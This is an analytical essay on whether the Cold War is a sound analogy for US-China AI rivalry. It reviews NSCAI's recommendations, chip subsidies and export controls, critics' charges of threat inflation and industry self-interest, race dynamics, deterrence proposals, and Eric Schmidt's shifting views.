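Congress exceeded the commission's request on chips but fell far short of it on AI research. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 included $52 billion for chip production and research, as SCSP notes. The AI research figure below comes from CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

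| | NSCAI's goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | about $35 billion | $52 billion, including research |
| Non-defense AI research, fiscal 2025 | $16 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| New technology agency | $20 billion a year | $20 billion authorized over five years, for a new NSF directorate |
| All federal R&D | at least 1% of GDP | about 0.6% in 2023 |

The commission favored the chip subsidies but did not cause them. Members of Congress introduced the original bill in June 2020, and Congress created the program, without funding it, in a defense law that took effect two months before the commission's final report. Chip companies lobbied hard for the funding, and a shortage that stopped car production made it popular. The new NSF directorate also had an earlier source, the Endless Frontier Act, a 2020 Senate bill.

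The subsidies have had some success. ITIF (2025) reports that companies have announced $450 billion in chip and electronics investment since 2022, and projects that the United States could make nearly 30 percent of the most advanced chips by 2032 if companies carry out all their plans. Oxman (2026), testifying for the technology industry, put China's planned investment at $142 billion, $67 billion more than all the support under the American law. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned chip grants into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's assurance that it did not want a state-directed economy.

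The commission's proposals for new institutions mostly failed or shrank. Presidents Biden and Trump never created the council and instead ran technology policy through existing offices and advisers. Congress did not pass a second National Defense Education Act. The digital service academy, which the commission had imagined as a school for government technologists, became a Pentagon scholarship program called the Cyber and Digital Service Academy.

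Immigration policy moved away from the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards and to grant green cards to foreign students who earned doctorates in technical fields. The House passed a version of the second proposal in 2022, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

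The National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power and data that large companies have, is still incomplete. Congress set up a task force to plan it in the same defense law, and in 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began a small pilot in January 2024, partly with resources that companies donated. The case that NSCAI influenced this policy is stronger, because several of its early recommendations went into that law, as Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* reports. But researchers at Stanford had also campaigned for a national research cloud.

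The science dialogue with China never took the form the commission wanted. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NSCAI had urged Washington to seek that commitment. A month later the two governments renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation but left out critical and emerging technologies, which the commission had wanted to discuss.

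Export controls are the clearest case of the government going further than NSCAI advised. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines. Allen (2023) describes the rules as a reversal of nearly three decades of policy, because they no longer depended on who was buying a product or what it was for. NSCAI had wanted to keep the older approach for AI chips. Its warning about sweeping controls concerned general-use chips, so the 2022 rules did not strictly contradict it, but they went well beyond the certificates and sales reports NSCAI had proposed.

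The chip rules have changed repeatedly since then. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, which the Commerce Department judged nearly as good for training AI models. The department tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024 and January 2025 (Allen 2025). President Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far stronger chip than those it had designed for that market, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule tightening controls on remote access, by which Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries.

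The government followed the commission more closely on chipmaking machines, though only in part. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure that began before NSCAI reported, and in 2023 both the Dutch and the Japanese restricted some older equipment. Many immersion machines still reached China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* finds that toolmakers have continued to sell China vast quantities of highly capable equipment, and that state-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024. Ball (2025) told Congress that the controls had large gaps, and CNAS (2026) reports that ASML was still selling and servicing machines in China.

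These gaps matter because China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used immersion machines to make the 7-nanometer chip that Huawei put in a phone in 2023. Even so, the two-generation lead has roughly held. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC and quoted an industry analyst saying Chinese companies had also been two generations behind five and ten years earlier. The lead therefore predates the 2022 controls. The controls may have kept China from closing it, but the fact that it stayed the same size is weak evidence that they did.

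## Objections to using the Cold War comparison

Critics of the comparison mostly worry about what American officials will do if they treat China as a second Soviet Union. Few deny that China is a serious rival, and some object to claims that NSCAI and Schmidt never made.

### Threat inflation and the missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Gaither Committee, a panel that advised President Eisenhower, warned of this in 1957, and the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were much too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, but the United States was ahead. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The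 journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the Soviets had just four ICBMs when the United States had dozens.

The analysts knew little about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, so they estimated how many its factories could build and assumed it would build that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy expanded the American missile force even after the new estimates, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to expand its own, and by the early 1970s the Soviet arsenal had caught up.

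Critics see the same pattern in forecasts about Chinese AI, which often start from Beijing's plans and budgets. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* accuses the commission of reviving the old claim of a weapons gap and quotes a passage from the body of its report that likens AI's reach to the missile age. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and found that one of the main criticisms was exaggeration of the Chinese threat. They also cite a study of Chinese military writing in which most defense experts expected the United States to stay ahead in military AI.

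The warning carries more weight from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI program, and then the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. It dates back at least to ITIF's 2021 podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, released six months after the commission reported. Asked how he had measured American leadership in military AI, Shanahan said he did not want to return to "the missile gap myth that we experienced in the 1960s." He was not accusing NSCAI, which he had supported as a special government employee, according to The Gradient Podcast's *Lt. General Jack Shanahan*. He thought Americans understood China's commercial AI well and that China was catching up very quickly. He called military AI "a little bit of a black hole" because the intelligence agencies did not know what to collect and each country was guessing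 how fast the other was moving.

Shanahan's distinction answers part of the objection. Anyone can download and test the open Chinese models, which was not possible with Soviet missiles. Government testers have put the best of these models months behind American ones. Some of the critics' evidence is also out of date. For example, He and Heeks cite a count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, but Stanford's 2026 index put the ratio below two to one.

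The objection is much stronger for military AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in March 2026. That ranks China first among America's rivals but does not show how close it is to the United States.

In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, Shanahan (2023) told a Senate forum that exaggerated claims were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation." He wanted the United States and China to hold talks, and he wanted continuously updated comparisons of their military AI. He rejected the idea that the United States had lost the AI race, since the Chinese military has similar trouble using AI at scale, but he said that the United States should not slow down. He was still challenging the "arms race" story in CNAS's *Scaling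 Laws* (2025). One can therefore accept his warning about a new missile gap and still want much of the investment that NSCAI recommended.

### Who gains from the race story

Several commissioners came from companies that sell computing services to the government, and the commission asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders." Vanian (2020) pointed out in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”* that Schmidt had invested in AI startups and owned a huge stake in Google's parent company while he was calling for more federal money. Some of the critics He and Heeks review add that Schmidt warned Washington about China while looking to invest in Chinese AI.

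Companies also used the race to resist regulation. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, published a timeline of how those firms had used the race to argue against rules on antitrust, privacy and algorithms. At the 2020 event that Vanian covered, Representative Will Hurd said that breaking up great American companies was no way to out-compete China, and Schmidt made a similar point. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which any rule that slows domestic developers looks like a mistake because beating the rival matters most.

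This is good evidence of interest, but it isn't evidence that the commission was wrong about China. Transformer recounts one case in which a claim about China appears to have been both self-interested and wrong. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

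Nothing comparable has come to light about NSCAI's forecast. Its weak point is that the commissioners supported their claim of Chinese parity partly with an essay by their own chair. The two abstentions over conflicts of interest concerned other chapters, so they did not make that claim more independent.

Companies also have different commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants tighter controls, and both say that their policy would help America win. Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded two of the research organizations that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy on China. Dismissing every claim from an interested party would rule out most of what has been written on the subject.

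### A self-fulfilling race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because officials who think they are behind will treat safety checks as delays and stop cooperating with the other side. If the talk starts a real race, both sides have more reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict rises. A clear victory could give the winner dangerous power over everyone else.

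In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that governments would protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and restrict the movement of talent as an arms race accelerated. The phrase "AI cold war" dates from the same year, when it appeared in a *Wired* headline, according to He and Heeks. They distinguish it from "race" and "competition", which can be purely commercial, whereas a cold war brings in military ideas. Zeng, whom they cite, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments and companies, which American rhetoric makes easier.

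ÓhÉigeartaigh has since gone further, saying that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI was "a fiction" from the start and in important ways still is (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body separate from NSCAI that Congress created in 2000, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely searched the 793-page report and found no evidence for Helberg's claim and only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending the race. He also found basic mistakes, such as describing OpenAI as a model. China's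 2017 plan does aim for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its target was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely reads as ordinary industrial growth. He accepts that the lack of evidence doesn't prove China isn't racing.

In a comment printed with Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning a race to AGI. China would presumably begin its own crash program once it saw that AGI was possible. With a lead of a year or two, Washington would then have to sabotage that program, attack it, or let it succeed. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Its founders feared a German bomb that never came close to completion, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

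Later evidence mostly supports Lovely. China's main plan for using AI across its economy does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They warn that the United States could lose such a race, stumble into war during it, or win and then lose control of the technology. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals.

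The strongest version of this objection, that American race talk started China's AI drive, does not fit the order of events. Beijing published its AI plan in July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese go champion Ke Jie, and most of the American alarm came afterwards. The race talk may still have made cooperation harder. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of President Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had undercut people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the kind of harm that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh predicted.

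Schmidt can fairly reply that he never asked for a Manhattan Project. In January 2020 he called talk of an arms race too simplistic and wanted discussions with China about AI safety, but his tone soon hardened. *Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon* (Heath, 2020) reports that he called that October for a national AI strategy based on "whatever it takes". In February 2021 Schmidt, who was born in 1955 and lived through most of the Cold War, told senators that "never before in my lifetime" had he been more worried about a rival soon displacing the United States, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress* (2021).

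His fullest answer is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They oppose an AGI Manhattan Project because China would not sit still while the United States tried to gain permanent superiority. They expect each country to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, first with spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. (Two months earlier Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.)

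The nuclear parallel is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under the AI version, a government would have to strike first, after deciding that a rival's research had gone too far. Satellite images can show a data center but not what its computers are doing. The paper is a good argument against a one-sided race, but its alternative could make a crisis more dangerous if either side misjudged the other's progress.

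### The same premise, opposite lessons

In their 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan described China as a harder rival than the Soviet Union, with a stronger economy, more skilled diplomacy and a more flexible ideology. But they thought the Cold War was a poor guide because the analogy exaggerated the threat to America's existence and understated China's ability to compete for a long time. American containment had rested on the hope that the Soviet system would eventually break up or mellow. Campbell and Sullivan saw no good reason to expect that of China, so they wanted the two countries to compete while accepting that both would remain major powers.

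Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Commentary* in 2024, writing that the Soviets had at times tried to remake the world but never had the scientific, technological or economic means, and that "China does." He therefore wanted the United States to pursue supremacy in AI and thought a pause in American development would give China an advantage.

Herman differs from Campbell and Sullivan mainly about what China wants, and his case about its intentions is much weaker than his case about its means. He believes that all Chinese AI research serves a single goal, global hegemony, and he describes the industry as centralized and regimented. That is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's argument that a dynamic private sector makes China stronger than the Soviet Union. Herman also claims that Chinese law automatically gives the military anything private companies develop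 in AI. No law does that, although a 2017 law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.

Sullivan rejected the analogy but still supported a tough policy as President Biden's national security adviser. In September 2022 he told an SCSP conference that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." The administration imposed sweeping chip controls three weeks later. Like Herman, Sullivan had concluded that a stronger rival called for a larger American lead, though he still expected to coexist with China.

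### Third countries and arms control

Many governments do not want to join either side. The Asia Times argues that casting the rivalry as democracy against autocracy could alienate them. (It attributes SCSP's 2022 report to NSCAI, a common mistake.) He and Heeks give several examples of countries avoiding a choice between the two powers. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to cooperate on AI with both China and the United States. An AI adviser to the president of South Korea, an American ally, wants to sell Korean systems to countries wary of both powers. Japan and South Korea have also been reluctant to back every American export control, and the controls on chipmaking machines depend on allies.

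The two-bloc picture is fairly accurate for the most advanced models, which come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese companies. It is less accurate for the rest of the industry. By one count of company patents, the European Union is level with China. NSCAI also considered other countries and wanted a coalition of allies, and Schmidt warned in 2020 that the world could split into technological spheres of influence. But a plan for allies has little relevance to a country like Indonesia that wants to buy from both sides. The United States faced the same problem in the Cold War, when India and many other states stayed out of both blocs.

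The Cold War is a more hopeful precedent for arms control than the critics sometimes allow. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their missiles in 1972. NSCAI was less hopeful about autonomous weapons and rejected a binding ban because Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", as the Arms Control Association reported. It did take up proposals from a group of arms control experts for human control of every decision about nuclear weapons and for automatic "tripwires" to stop command systems from escalating a conflict without human approval.

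The commission's distrust also has a Cold War precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest such program in history. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the satellite images used to count missile silos could not show what was happening inside laboratories. AI is more like biological weapons in this respect, since Rendall and colleagues note that it is harder to count than planes and missiles. Agreements about conduct, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, are therefore easier to reach than limits on what each side may build, though they too are hard to verify.

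Herman dismisses hopes for international limits on AI, including those Schmidt and Henry Kissinger expressed in *The Age of AI*. But the United States and China have kept talking. In CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026), Shanahan described unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, and AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing that May.

### Schmidt's views since 2025

Schmidt still regards China as the main rival. In April 2025 he told a House committee that if China reached superintelligence first, it would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict. That August, he and Selina Xu wrote in a *New York Times* essay that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on AGI, and that the United States risked falling behind China, which cared less about surpassing human intelligence and more about using the AI it already had. The two warnings are compatible, but the second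 makes it seem less likely that China will race to build superintelligence.

In January 2026, Schmidt told an audience in Davos that Europe would end up depending on Chinese models, many of which are free to download, unless it paid for its own. This concern is more about market share in third countries than about military power.

Schmidt has changed his view of how China might win and what Washington should do about it, but hardly changed his view of how serious a rival China is. In 2020 he expected China to take the overall lead in AI within five to ten years, and he already listed wider use of new technology among its likely advantages. By 2026 this wider use had become one of his main concerns. He once called the arms race too simplistic an idea, but he has since proposed a form of deterrence modeled on nuclear deterrence. That brings him closer to the Cold War than he was when he first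 compared China with the Soviet Union.
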